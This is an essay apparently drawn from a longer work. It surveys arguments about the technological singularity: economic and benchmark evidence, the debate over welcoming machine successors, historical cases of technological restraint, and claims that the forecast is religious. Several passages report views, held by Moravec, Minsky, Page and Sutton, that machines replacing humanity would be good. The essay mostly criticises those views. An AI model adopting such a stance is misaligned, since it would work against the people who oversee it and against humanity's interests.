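According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves argued that to get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate one without understanding it, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three unlikely to happen in time, mainly because of what they called the complexity brake: as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. Unlike the smooth doubling of transistors,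 progress in such fields comes in irregular flashes of insight between long stretches of slow laboratory work.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen didn't seem to have read the book, which he had written to answer objections of this sort. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post, quotes the main points of his reply:

- Nobody can predict the path of one molecule of gas, but the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of the whole gas very well. Technology is similar, with unpredictable projects adding up to a predictable trend.
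- "Until they don't" is true of a single technology. When vacuum tubes could shrink no further, pressure grew to find a replacement, and researchers found one.
- The brain can't be as complicated as Allen thinks, because its design has to fit in the genome. That leaves only tens of millions of bytes to specify about 100 trillion connections, so the connections must be highly repetitive.

The comparison with gas is weak. A gas is predictable because it contains an enormous number of molecules that move largely independently, whereas researchers read each other's papers and depend on the same few funders. The laws of gases also follow from the mechanics of the molecules, but Kurzweil's curve is only a trend in Popper's sense. One of the conditions behind it, identified in the point about vacuum tubes, is that customers keep wanting faster computers.

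Kurzweil's argument from the genome is stronger, but it limits only the length of the recipe, and a short recipe can still be very hard to find. He added that people learn a great deal from experience and that AI systems could too. This is close to what happened with language models. A few hundred lines of code are enough to define and train a small one, and nearly everything it can do comes from the text it learns from.

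Allen and Greaves may well have been right about the brain, which neuroscientists still don't understand in anything like the detail Kurzweil wanted. But they were wrong to think that the software had to wait for that understanding. AI researchers built software from scratch and made a lot of progress without a theory of how people think. Kurzweil, who had also put most of his hopes in studying the brain, was more accurate about the timing than about the method.

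### What the economists measured

If an explosion were coming, it might show up in economic statistics. The Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of it there in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015. He thought the main question was how easily computing can replace everything else. Suppose a restaurant spends 4% of its costs on computing. If it still needs the same cooks, rent and food, even free computing saves it only 4%. Growth explodes only if ever cheaper computing can replace the cooks, or if customers switch their spending from meals to things that computers make.

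Nordhaus tested whether a singularity was near. If it were, productivity and wages should be growing faster and faster, and capital, especially computers and software, should be taking a rising share of income. The economy failed most of the tests. Productivity growth, for example, had slowed. Capital's share had risen, as the theory requires, but so slowly that the singularity would be many decades off.

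Nordhaus's data stopped before language models, so somebody needs to repeat his tests. The tests also measure the economy rather than the machines. His results count against Kurzweil's claim that the acceleration is already visible all around us, but a laboratory could build a superhuman machine before growth figures showed any acceleration.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, bears more directly on the equations. They compared how fast technologies improved with how much effort went into improving them. The number of transistors on a chip had grown by about 35% a year since the early 1970s, but the research effort behind it, measured as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, had risen eighteenfold by 2014. Each researcher was therefore adding about one-eighteenth as much to the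 growth rate. They also found falling research productivity in farming, medicine and the American economy as a whole.

In Kurzweil's model, the growth rate is proportional to N. If N means research effort, an eighteenfold increase should have made chips improve eighteen times as fast, but they improved at the same rate as before. Sustaining exponential progress took exponentially growing effort, not the steady effort he assumed. If effort had stayed at its 1971 level, progress would presumably have slowed drastically, and Moore's law would not have held.

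The same difficulty could limit machines that improve themselves. In *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*, Ramez Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. A machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design one 40% better than itself, which could design one 19% better still. The gains would keep shrinking, and no later machine would be more than twice as intelligent as the first. Nobody knows whether difficulty really grows with the square. Machines that can do research could also supply the extra effort that Bloom and his colleagues say progress needs, and firms can copy a program much faster than universities can train a scientist.

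### The curves of 2025 and 2026

People now have much the same argument about direct measurements of AI. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a system can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later found an error that had inflated recent figures by up to 20%.

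In METR's data of January 2026, the doubling time is about 196 days counting from 2019 and 89 days counting from 2024. The speedup is either the double exponential Kurzweil described or a switch to a steeper S-curve that will level off again. By contrast, the best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024 but has followed roughly a straight line since then. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was still on that line in September 2026.

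Some of the levelling off comes from the tests. When Epoch released the hardest tier of its FrontierMath problems in July 2025, the best system solved about 5%. Fourteen months later, Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set. Scores can't go above 100%, so they will trace an S-curve on any such test even if the systems' ability doesn't. METR has a similar problem. It warned in May 2026 that it can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours with its current tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours.

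Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that, if the trend holds, AI systems could be doing tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. If the length of task they can do starts at 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours by about July 2028. At the older rate of doubling every seven months, it would take until the spring of 2030. These are only extrapolations, and even if the trend holds, a system would fail at tasks of that length half the time.

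Several people expect the curves to flatten. The philosopher Toby Ord predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+", after writing a series of essays on how much computing power the recent gains have required. Naam argued in September 2026 that newer models had hardly improved on the real research tasks OpenAI uses as a test. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, says language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. Kurzweil could agree, because a dead end for language models would be the top of another S-curve, and LeCun is already working on a replacement.

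Ord's worry is harder for Kurzweil to answer, because it concerns the spending that his equations take for granted. In the spring of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion that year, much of it in data centres, which was 77% more than in 2025. At that growth rate, they would be spending more than today's annual world output by 2035. The growth of this spending, Kurzweil's N, therefore has to slow within a few years, and the machines' own research would have to make up the difference for progress to continue at the same pace. The slowdown could come sooner, because the companies' boards decide on the spending every year.

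## 1994 to 2005: whether to resist or welcome machine successors

Between 1994 and 2005, several well-known technologists accepted roughly the same forecast, that machines would match the human brain within a few decades and then surpass it, but they disagreed about whether to welcome this. Minsky and Moravec looked forward to it. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wanted to prevent it. Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who was trying to build artificial brains, expected a world war over the question.

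### From "it will happen" to "it is good"

Moravec was content for machines to succeed humanity because he thought of them as the "children of our minds". In his book *Robot* (1999), he advised people to give the machines every advantage and then "bow out when we can no longer contribute". In *Superhumanism*, a profile for *Wired*, Platt reports that Moravec expected robots to displace humans some time after 2040, thought they would love us, and asked whether anyone wanted more millennia of "the same old human soap opera".

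Minsky (1994), in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, reached a similar view by extrapolating from medicine. Surgeons already replace worn-out organs. Minsky expected them to attach new devices to the brain and eventually to replace every part of it, by which time the patient would be a machine. He therefore saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them". He concluded that robots will inherit the earth, "but they will be our children". He added that we owe our minds to all the creatures that lived and died in the course of evolution, and that our job is to keep their work from ending in "meaningless waste".

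When he tried out his ideas on several groups, at least three quarters of the people seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. But his scientist friends said they could use several more centuries.

Neither man set out his reasoning in steps, but it seems to go like this:

1. Machines will succeed humans.
2. They will carry on what is valuable about humans, such as knowledge, curiosity and culture.
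3. What matters is that these things continue, and it makes no difference who or what carries them on.
4. So succession is good, or at any rate no great loss.

The first step does not support the conclusion. A comet's collision with Earth could also be certain, and nobody would call it good for that reason. At most, certainty shows that resistance is a waste of effort. The third step is the premise about value that the argument needs, and many people would reject it. If the inhabitants of a town had to give up their homes and their lives to a cleverer population, most would object even if the newcomers would take better care of the library.

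The second step is a factual claim, and in 1994 nobody knew what such machines would care about. Calling them children makes the claim sound safer than it is. Human children share their parents' biology, including most of the feelings that shape what people value, while a machine has only what its makers manage to put into it. Parents also die whether or not they have children, and they don't usually have to die to make room for them.

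Minsky's argument about waste is hard to defend. The creatures that died in the course of evolution weren't working towards a goal, so people can't fail them by leaving it unfinished. If people did owe them something, having human descendants would meet that obligation as well as building machine successors would.

### De Garis's war

In *The Artilect War* (2005), de Garis predicted that humanity would divide in the later part of this century over whether to build "artilects", his word for artificial intellects vastly more capable than a person. He called the people who want to build them Cosmists, because they think in terms of the whole cosmos and regard the work as humanity's destiny. Terrans oppose them because an artilect might come to see humans as pests. In his scenario, the Terrans have to strike first because they know they can't win once artilects exist, and the Cosmists arm themselves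 in anticipation. De Garis thought billions would die, given the weapons of the time. He sided with the Cosmists, though with misgivings.

The case for war depends on whom each side counts and how much it values artilects. Suppose, using figures that aren't de Garis's, that a war would kill three billion of eight billion people. A Terran who counts only people now alive should prefer war if the risk that artilects kill everybody is above three in eight. One who also counts the people who would otherwise be born in later centuries would fight over a much smaller risk. A Cosmist who thinks a single artilect is worth more than the human race would accept almost any number of deaths.

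People who disagree this deeply usually have options short of war, such as laws, treaties and delay, and de Garis gives these too little attention. His forecast of war is also hard to reconcile with the idea that succession is unavoidable, because the Terrans have a reason to fight only if they might win.

### Joy on self-replication

Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he ran into Kurzweil in a hotel bar. Kurzweil was arguing with Searle about whether people would become robots, and gave Joy part of his forthcoming book. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) says he was most troubled by a passage arguing that as society gets more complicated, people will gradually let machines make more of their decisions because the machines decide better, until switching them off "would amount to suicide". Joy turned the page and found that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the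 Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. He thought Kaczynski's actions were murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in the reasoning.

Joy worried about genetic engineering, robotics, and nanotechnology, which means building things molecule by molecule. The products of all three might copy themselves. A bomb goes off once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control". Minsky had calculated in 1994 that if each machine takes a week to copy itself, one machine becomes two after one week, four after two, and just over a billion after thirty. He saw this mainly as a way to get rich, by growing fields of tiny factories as farmers grow trees, though he too advised care with anything that reproduces. Joy imagined the same doubling continuing until the machines had consumed every living thing, which nanotechnologists called the "gray goo problem".

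Joy also thought these technologies would be easier to misuse than nuclear weapons. Making a bomb takes rare materials and large plants, but he expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, so that a small group or even one person could cause a catastrophe. He rejected defensive shields as well. Drexler had proposed a kind of planetary immune system made of nanomachines, and Joy pointed out that it might attack the planet instead.

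That left relinquishment, which to Joy meant limiting not only what people build but also "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He was fairly specific about what this would take:

- Inspectors would have to check companies and computer networks as well as government laboratories, on a scale nobody had attempted.
- Companies would have to show the inspectors their secrets, presumably in return for new legal protection of their inventions.
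- Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and report violations even if it cost them their careers.
- Everyone would lose some privacy.

Joy's account of the danger makes his remedy much harder to carry out. If knowledge alone is enough to cause harm, inspectors have nothing to look for, since a dangerous laboratory might be somebody's garage. It wouldn't help much if nearly everybody held back, either. Today's AI is easier to control in this respect, because companies can't easily hide the data centres where they train the most capable systems. But once a system is trained, other people can copy it and run it on far fewer machines, so inspectors would have to act before training finished.

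### The Stanford symposium

On 1 April 2000, within weeks of the essay's appearance, Joy had a chance to argue with the people he had quoted. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had organised a symposium at Stanford on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. Despite the date, the question was serious, as one of the speakers, the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly, insists in The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*

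Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), an audience member's report, estimates that 700 to 800 people attended. Hofstadter told them that he had stacked the panel. He wanted to discuss how people should treat machine minds, not whether such minds were possible, so nobody was there to argue Searle's side. Joy argued for caution more or less alone. He asked the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle whether nanotechnology was mainly offensive or defensive, but Merkle avoided the question. Merkle thought researchers had to move fast, or somebody with a different view of the world would move first. Kurzweil got a laugh with a made-up press release in which Joy gave up all work on hardware and software. About half an hour later, Kurzweil conceded that developing everything at full speed was probably naive.

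Moravec spoke after Joy and answered him directly. In organism.earth's transcript of *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, he compares society to an organism that evolves an immune system once there are germs to fight. Anyone can learn to make dynamite, he says, and society copes. He argues that an engineered disease, if released, might do considerable damage, but a thousand times as many people as made it would then work to defeat it.

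The Covid-19 pandemic was a fair test of Moravec's argument, whatever the origin of the virus. Scientists around the world mobilised and designed the first vaccines within weeks of seeing its genome, but testing them took most of a year, and millions of people died. His argument works for threats that leave enough survivors and time, and gray goo, by definition, leaves neither. The argument works even less well against superhuman machines, because the defenders' advantage in his example is their greater brainpower.

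Moravec also accepted Joy's point about small laboratories but drew the opposite conclusion. Because the work needs no special materials, he said, "the possibility of stopping them is essentially zero". Businesses also had a powerful incentive to continue. He recalled the slogan "automate, emigrate, or evaporate" from the 1980s, when American firms were losing to Japanese ones.

Two other replies to Joy came out that year. Max More of the Extropy Institute, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), called Joy's thoughts about relinquishment unrealistic. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, argued that the technologies were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight rather than relinquishment. But oversight works only if somebody can make unwilling researchers comply. If governments can do that well enough to prevent a disaster, they can presumably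 forbid some lines of research too. Kurzweil partly accepted this, since he elsewhere supported narrow bans, such as on nanomachines that can reproduce in the wild. He and Joy disagreed more about how much to relinquish than about whether relinquishment was possible.

### Critics of both sides

Brown, who had run Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Duguid, who studied the social side of technology at Berkeley, thought Joy and the enthusiasts were making the same mistake. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) call it tunnel vision. A forecaster looks only at the technology, extends its path, and leaves out how people will respond, so the result looks inevitable whether or not the forecaster welcomes it.

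Brown and Duguid gave good examples of predictions that failed. In 1940 a physicist at Caltech predicted household nuclear power and cars that ran on uranium. As late as 1974, they say, experts expected some 4,000 nuclear power stations in the United States by the end of the century, but there were only about 100 because of costs, accidents, protests and regulators. Malthus's theory implied that population would double every 25 years while food supplies grew by a fixed amount, so after 200 years there would be 256 times as many people and nine times as much food. The population grew about sixfold, partly because people in cities chose to have smaller families. Brown and Duguid add that exaggerating a threat can itself do harm, since Malthus's forecast helped to justify cruel treatment of the poor.

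Their most recent example was genetically modified food. In the late 1990s both supporters and opponents thought nothing could stop it. Then consumers refused to buy it, European governments created legal obstacles, and by January 2001 one supporter was calling it dead. That was premature, since farmers planted about 44 million hectares of modified crops in 2000 and more than 200 million in 2023, though hardly any in the European Union. Society did respond, and Europeans largely got the outcome they wanted at home, but the technology still spread elsewhere. Keeping a superhuman machine out of Europe would be little comfort, because it could affect Europeans wherever somebody built it.

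Brown and Duguid also doubted the technology itself. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with a five-year-old's grasp of language and common sense. At a robotics conference in 2000, experts collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace humans at zero on a scale from zero to five. Brown and Duguid were extrapolating too, from decades of slow progress, and language models have since proved them wrong about language. Their argument about society doesn't depend on these doubts, but it doesn't guarantee that society will respond in time, and they didn't claim it did. They thought warnings like Joy's were useful because they lead people to act, which keeps the predictions from coming true.

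Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, objected to the beliefs behind the forecast and thought Joy had accepted too many of them. *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000) calls these beliefs "cybernetic totalism". They include the ideas that people are only patterns of information, that subjective experience is an illusion or doesn't matter, and that software will improve as fast as hardware. Ten years earlier, a program on Lanier's laptop had taken an hour to index his files. By 2000 he had a much faster laptop, but the job took all night. Part of the reason is that the work often grows faster than the data. If a program has to compare every file with every other, ten times as many files means a hundred times as many comparisons, so a computer that is ten times as fast still takes ten times as long. Lanier foresaw a "planet of helpdesks", where nearly everyone would have a job keeping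 the computers running.

Jaron Lanier complained that programs break before they bend, so they demand perfection in a world that "prefers statistics". He was right about a lot of ordinary software, but neural networks are statistical, and they got much better as hardware improved.

Lanier's other argument, which has lasted better, is about value. He imagines each person drawing a "circle of empathy" around everything that deserves to be treated as roughly an equal. He says that whether to include computers is ultimately a matter of faith, and he leaves them out. He also doubts that people could recognise a superior being. This is a problem for Minsky and Moravec, because somebody would have to judge whether the machines were carrying on what is valuable about humans. In *One Half an Argument*, published on Edge, Kurzweil agrees with Lanier that it is a mistake to dismiss subjective experience.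 If so, machines that experienced nothing would be poor successors, and nobody has a reliable test for whether a machine experiences anything.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (The New Atlantis, 2003), the political scientist Charles Rubin challenged the premise that machine succession would be good. He called Moravec, Kurzweil and their allies "extinctionists" because they presented the end of biological humanity as both necessary and desirable. Rubin asked whom they meant by "we". Moravec offered people immortality as software, but admitted that they would have to discard parts of themselves to keep up with their competitors, until their memories and interests ended up "in a dusty archive". By then, Rubin argued, the people who were promised immortality would no longer exist. The attractions of the machine future, such as endless health and satisfaction, appeal to beings with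 human bodies and fears, and the successors would have neither.

Rubin compares people trying to imagine their successors' lives to a lemur, which could never have imagined a good human life. If people can't judge those lives, they can't know whether they would be good or bad. Rubin only needs to show that people can't know they would be good, since it's the extinctionists who are asking people to give something up. In response to the claim of inevitability, he writes that even if there is going to be an evolutionary struggle, "there is no reason to give up before it is fairly underway". He doesn't explain how to win it, though, and concedes that limiting the power of computers isn't promising because people find them so useful.

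### When people have held back

Joy thought history offered reasons for hope, but also a warning in the atomic bomb. The physicists at Los Alamos had started work because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first, yet they carried on after Germany surrendered. Joy attributed this mostly to momentum, since the first test was nearly ready.

Joy's main reason for hope was that countries had given up biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969 without waiting for other countries, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the weapons. The reasoning, as Joy explains it, was that these weapons take great effort to develop, but poorer countries and terrorists can copy them cheaply once they exist, so the United States would be safer if it never developed them. The same could be true of superhuman machines, if the first country to build one makes it easy for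 others to follow.

But the convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union, one of the three governments responsible for it, broke it from the start. Its secret programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, deaths that Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. The outside world learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

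This counts against any agreement on AI that relies on trust. But it doesn't fit Vinge's argument very well. He thought that a country that forbids itself an advantage only ensures that someone else gets it. The Soviet Union did get the weapons, but they did it hardly any good, and the United States, which had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, lost nothing it needed. A superhuman machine might be a much bigger advantage, though, and companies make money from each step towards it, which was not true of anthrax.

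The pause on recombinant DNA, which ended with the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, went more smoothly. The scientists there matched each kind of experiment to a level of containment and ruled out the most dangerous ones for the time being. The next year the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research in America, made similar rules a condition of its grants. It relaxed them as years went by without an accident. The biologists knew which experiments they were worried about, few laboratories could do them, and there was hardly any industry yet. Similarly, only a handful of companies can afford to train the largest AI systems, but AI already has an established industry, and no single funder can set the terms. The biologists also found it easier to stop because they expected to resume work once they had rules.

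Unlike the two earlier cases, CFCs were a product that many companies were already selling. They were in refrigerators and spray cans all over the world when scientists found that they were destroying the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production, and they later agreed to end it. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Somebody cheated on this treaty too, and in 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again. Unlike the biological weapons treaty, this one had a way to catch cheats, because the gas shows up in the air. Chemical companies also had substitutes they could sell. Whether AI has substitutes depends on what buyers want. A hospital can make do with a system that only helps read scans, but a narrow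 system like that wouldn't be enough for a government that wants to outthink every rival.

These cases refute the claim that people never give up a useful or powerful technology. But people might still be unable to give up superhuman machines, because the rewards may be larger than in any of these cases and cheating may be easier to hide than a gas leak.

### Page, Sutton and the replies to them

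By the 2010s, people with great influence over AI had taken up the case for welcoming successors. In the best-known story, which the physicist Max Tegmark tells in *Life 3.0* (2017), Google co-founder Larry Page had a long argument with Elon Musk at a party in California. According to Tegmark, Page said that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in the evolution of the cosmos, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. When Musk asked how he could be sure the machines wouldn't destroy everything people care about, Page accused him of being "speciesist", of treating some forms of life as inferior because they were made of silicon. Musk has told the story many times. Page hasn't set out his views in public, so they are known mainly through Musk and Tegmark, who is Musk's friend.

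The word "speciesism" comes from the animal rights movement, whose supporters argue that pain matters equally whatever species feels it. If machines can suffer, the argument applies to them too. But giving machines equal consideration doesn't require humans to make way for them, since humans would count for no less than before. People can object to being replaced without believing that machines are inferior to them.

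Richard Sutton has argued for succession openly and in more detail. He is a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* he said that people should prepare for succession and not resist it. Interviewed on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* in September 2025, he gave four reasons to think it inevitable:

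1. Humanity has no single government or shared view that could decide how the world should go.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain the most resources and power.

The first reason is a version of the competition argument, and it assumes that cooperation requires more than it does. The countries that got rid of CFCs had no common government and disagreed about nearly everything else, but they only needed to agree on one thing and have a way to check compliance. The fourth reason is true of humans and chimpanzees but not among humans, since the cleverest people rarely run countries. Whether machines would be more like a new species or clever employees depends on how much independence people give them.

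Sutton then describes succession as the latest stage in the history of the universe, which has gone from dust to stars, to planets and life, and now to beings designed by other beings. He thinks people should be proud to have brought about such a large change. But he says it's up to us whether to see the machines as our offspring and celebrate them, or as strangers and be horrified. He is honest to present this as a choice, because his four reasons don't settle it.

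In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that companies train AI systems without being able to choose the goals those systems end up with. If so, the successors probably wouldn't carry on human curiosity or kindness, and might fill the universe with something nobody would have thought worth having. This is an objection to the second, factual step of the old argument, and it should trouble even someone who would happily hand over to worthy successors. The same worry is behind some of the calls in 2026 to slow AI development. A successionist could answer that training will improve, but that is a reason to wait until it has.

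In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit asks instead why the view attracts people. He suggests that believing AI might end humanity is painful, particularly for those helping to build it, so people are drawn to ideas that make the prospect seem noble or unavoidable. Weizenbaum made much the same complaint about his colleagues in 1976. Kulveit may well be right about some of the view's supporters, but his explanation doesn't fit Moravec, who was already looking forward to his "mind children" when the best robot in his laboratory took five hours to cross a room.

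## 1997 to 2012: the charge that the prediction is religious

Scholars of religion asked why people believe machines will succeed humanity. Several thought the forecast appealed to people because it resembled a story they already knew, in which this world is broken, a better one is coming soon, and those who enter it will live forever. In the introduction to *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, an interview with Kurzweil, the novelist Cory Doctorow admitted he couldn't tell whether the singularity was "a technical belief system or a spiritual one".

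Calling the prediction religious can mean that it came from religion, that it resembles religion, or that people believe it without evidence. Only the third would be a reason to reject the prediction.

### Noble on where the hope came from

David Noble, a historian at York University in Toronto, meant the title of *The Religion of Technology* (1997) literally. In a passage quoted in In Trust's *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan*, he argues that technology and religion "have evolved together" and that technology is still full of religious belief as a result.

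Noble's story begins with the ninth-century philosopher John Scotus Erigena, who thought the mechanical arts could help people recover the likeness to God that Adam lost. In the thirteenth century, the friar Roger Bacon expected inventions to help Christians withstand the Antichrist. Noble's chapter on AI starts with Descartes, who wanted to free the immortal mind from the fallen body. It then covers George Boole, a devout mathematician whose algebra underlies digital computers, and ends with researchers who hope to move their minds into machines.

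Some of the evidence for the charge is thin. *Of God and the Machine*, a favourable review in the Los Angeles Times, repeats Noble's quotation from Turing that people who build thinking machines are "instruments of His will providing mansions for the souls He creates". But Turing was answering the objection that God gives souls only to humans, and he wrote in the same passage that theological arguments didn't much impress him.

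The reviewer for The New York Review of Books also objected to Noble's treatment of "Trinity", the code name of the first atomic test, as a sign of Christian longing. By the same reasoning, the reviewer argued, the names of NASA's Mercury and Apollo missions would show that its engineers believed in Roman and Greek gods. The reviewer added that Noble admits most of the AI researchers he discusses were professed agnostics or atheists, and that Christian hopes can hardly explain Soviet rockets or Japanese inventions.

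Michael Barnes, a professor of religious studies, thinks Noble had cause and effect backwards. In Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles’ “The Religion of Technology”*, he suggests that medieval people wanted better tools and then found reasons their church would accept. Horse collars and windmills were spreading before the prophecies that Noble says inspired such work. Barnes also complains that Noble never estimates how many engineers connected their work with their faith.

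Even if Noble is right about the history, that history isn't evidence against the forecast. Boole's religion, for example, led him to study the laws of thought, but his algebra doesn't depend on religious belief.

### Geraci's comparison

Robert Geraci, a religious studies scholar at Manhattan College in New York, compared the writings of Moravec and Kurzweil with early Jewish and Christian apocalypses, texts in which God reveals how the present world will end. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three main elements in the apocalypses and found the same ones in the modern writings: alienation from the world, hope for a heavenly new one, and purified bodies to live there. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, and Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, add detail. The ancient examples below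 come from books Geraci names.

| Feature | Ancient text | Moravec or Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| The body holds the mind or spirit back | Paul writes that flesh and blood can't inherit the kingdom of God | A person is a pattern in the brain, which would do better in a machine |
| Alienation | Ezra laments that people have minds, because they perish and know it (4 Ezra) | Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of death |
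| A fixed plan, soon to be completed | God has measured out the times and won't change them (4 Ezra) | Evolution leads inexorably to the singularity, which Kurzweil expects in 2045 |
| A new world | A new heaven and a new earth (Revelation) | Machines spread through space and leave "a subtler world, with less action and even more thought" (Moravec) |
| New bodies | The righteous become like angels (2 Baruch) | In a virtual environment, "a virtual body will do just fine" (Kurzweil) |
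| The dead return | Paul expects the dead to rise | Future minds simulate the dead so well that they live again (Moravec) |
| Two stages | Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before its final destruction (Revelation) | Robots give people a life of leisure before machines replace biological life (Moravec) |

Moravec's and Kurzweil's predictions closely resemble the ancient apocalypses but leave out a large part of the story. In the apocalypses, God defeats the wicked and rescues the good people they made suffer. Moravec and Kurzweil predict no Last Judgment, and they want to overcome slow learning and short lives rather than wicked people.

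The source of certainty also differs, which matters more for the claim of inevitability. In an apocalypse, God has decided on the ending and nobody can stop him. Geraci points out that almost all the modern authors reject this God. They keep the certainty, but in their version people have to build the new world, and people can change their minds. A reader who knows the older story may not notice that nobody now guarantees the ending. This seems to me the best use of Geraci's comparison, though it's a guess about readers' psychology that he didn't test.

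Geraci compares the West with Japan, where people in the Shinto tradition find spiritual power in manufactured objects as well as natural ones. Shinto priests performed rites when early industrial robots arrived in factories, and workers gave the machines flowers. Geraci takes this as evidence that other cultures can imagine a future with robots that doesn't involve leaving the body behind. The comparison suggests that Moravec and Kurzweil didn't get their picture of the future from the technology alone, but it doesn't show that the picture is wrong.

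Geraci's evidence about influence is mixed. Of the robotics enthusiasts he surveyed, 30% had read at least one of the books, but people can read a book without believing it. About 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on the first graduate programme at Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found. Yet at Carnegie Mellon's robotics institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told Geraci they had never discussed such claims before, which suggests that engineers don't need these religious beliefs to build robots.

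### What a resemblance can show

In 1806 Thomas Jefferson wrote to Edward Jenner, the pioneer of vaccination, that future nations would know of smallpox only from history. He too was predicting that an ancient evil would vanish and that people with altered bodies would live in a better world. This resemblance to the Book of Revelation had no effect on whether the prediction came true. Smallpox disappeared because people vaccinated each other for 170 years, and the last natural case was in 1977.

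Geraci mostly avoids this mistake, since he says his analysis matters whether or not the predictions are accurate. But in a 2018 essay for CenSAMM, a British centre that studies apocalyptic movements, he asks why anyone should believe these promises when no apocalyptic vision has ever come true. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 such predictions. If the singularity is just the next item on that list, Laplace's rule of succession gives it about a 0.5% chance of coming true.

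Any list of past predictions of the end of humanity will contain only failures, however, because nobody would be left to record a success. The singularity belongs on the list only if its supporters have no better evidence than the earlier prophets had, and Geraci grants that their evidence is better. He writes that measured progress in computing is at least more promising than a vision somebody had at night, although he doubts that such growth can last.

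### Bringsjord and colleagues on faith

Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, made the charge about evidence, and published a fuller version with a third author in 2012. They were writing about beliefs that are both weighty and unseen, such as belief in miracles or in a coming singularity. They recognise three possible grounds for such a belief:

- Rationalists require a proof, or at least a good argument.
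- Empiricists require direct perception of the thing itself.
- Fideists believe without evidence, or even against it.

"Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" (2012) argues that the abstract arguments for the singularity fail and that everyday observation counts against it, since a sharp toddler could talk far better than any machine of 2011. It concludes that believers are fideists, people who rely on faith rather than reason, which might be acceptable in religion but isn't in science. The paper leaves open whether the singularity will happen.

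Taken strictly, Bringsjord and Bringsjord's scheme would turn many ordinary forecasts into articles of faith. Nobody has proved by logic that the Sun will swell into a red giant, or watched it do so, but astronomers have good evidence from other stars. The scheme does allow for a moderate rationalism that accepts arguments short of proof. But then whether the belief is rational depends on how good the arguments are, and calling the believers fideists doesn't help anyone judge that.

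One argument they attacked was Chalmers's, which assumes that people will eventually build human-level AI. They ask readers to suppose that human minds can do something no ordinary computer can, such as completing infinitely many steps. In that case no program could match a person, so the assumption isn't certain. Michael Anissimov, a supporter of the singularity idea, replied that there is no good reason to think brains can do this. He was right, and a bare possibility hardly affects Good's "more probable than not", but it does count against anyone who says the machines are certain to come.

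Vinge also replied, agreeing that pure rationalism is useless for discussing the singularity, but only because it isn't much use for anything outside mathematics. Scientists ideally test ideas by experiment, but people can rarely do that with the future, so he recommended imagining several scenarios and watching for signs of which one is coming true. He was happy for some entrepreneurs to act on faith, because without it there would be fewer failures but also fewer inventions.

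Bringsjord and his colleagues had suggested one such sign, a machine that could write a program for a simple function described in ordinary mathematical notation. Vinge thought this sounded possible with the computers of 2012. Language models now do it routinely and talk much better than toddlers, so the everyday observations that counted against the forecast in 2011 now support it somewhat.

### Nordmann on the missing "if"

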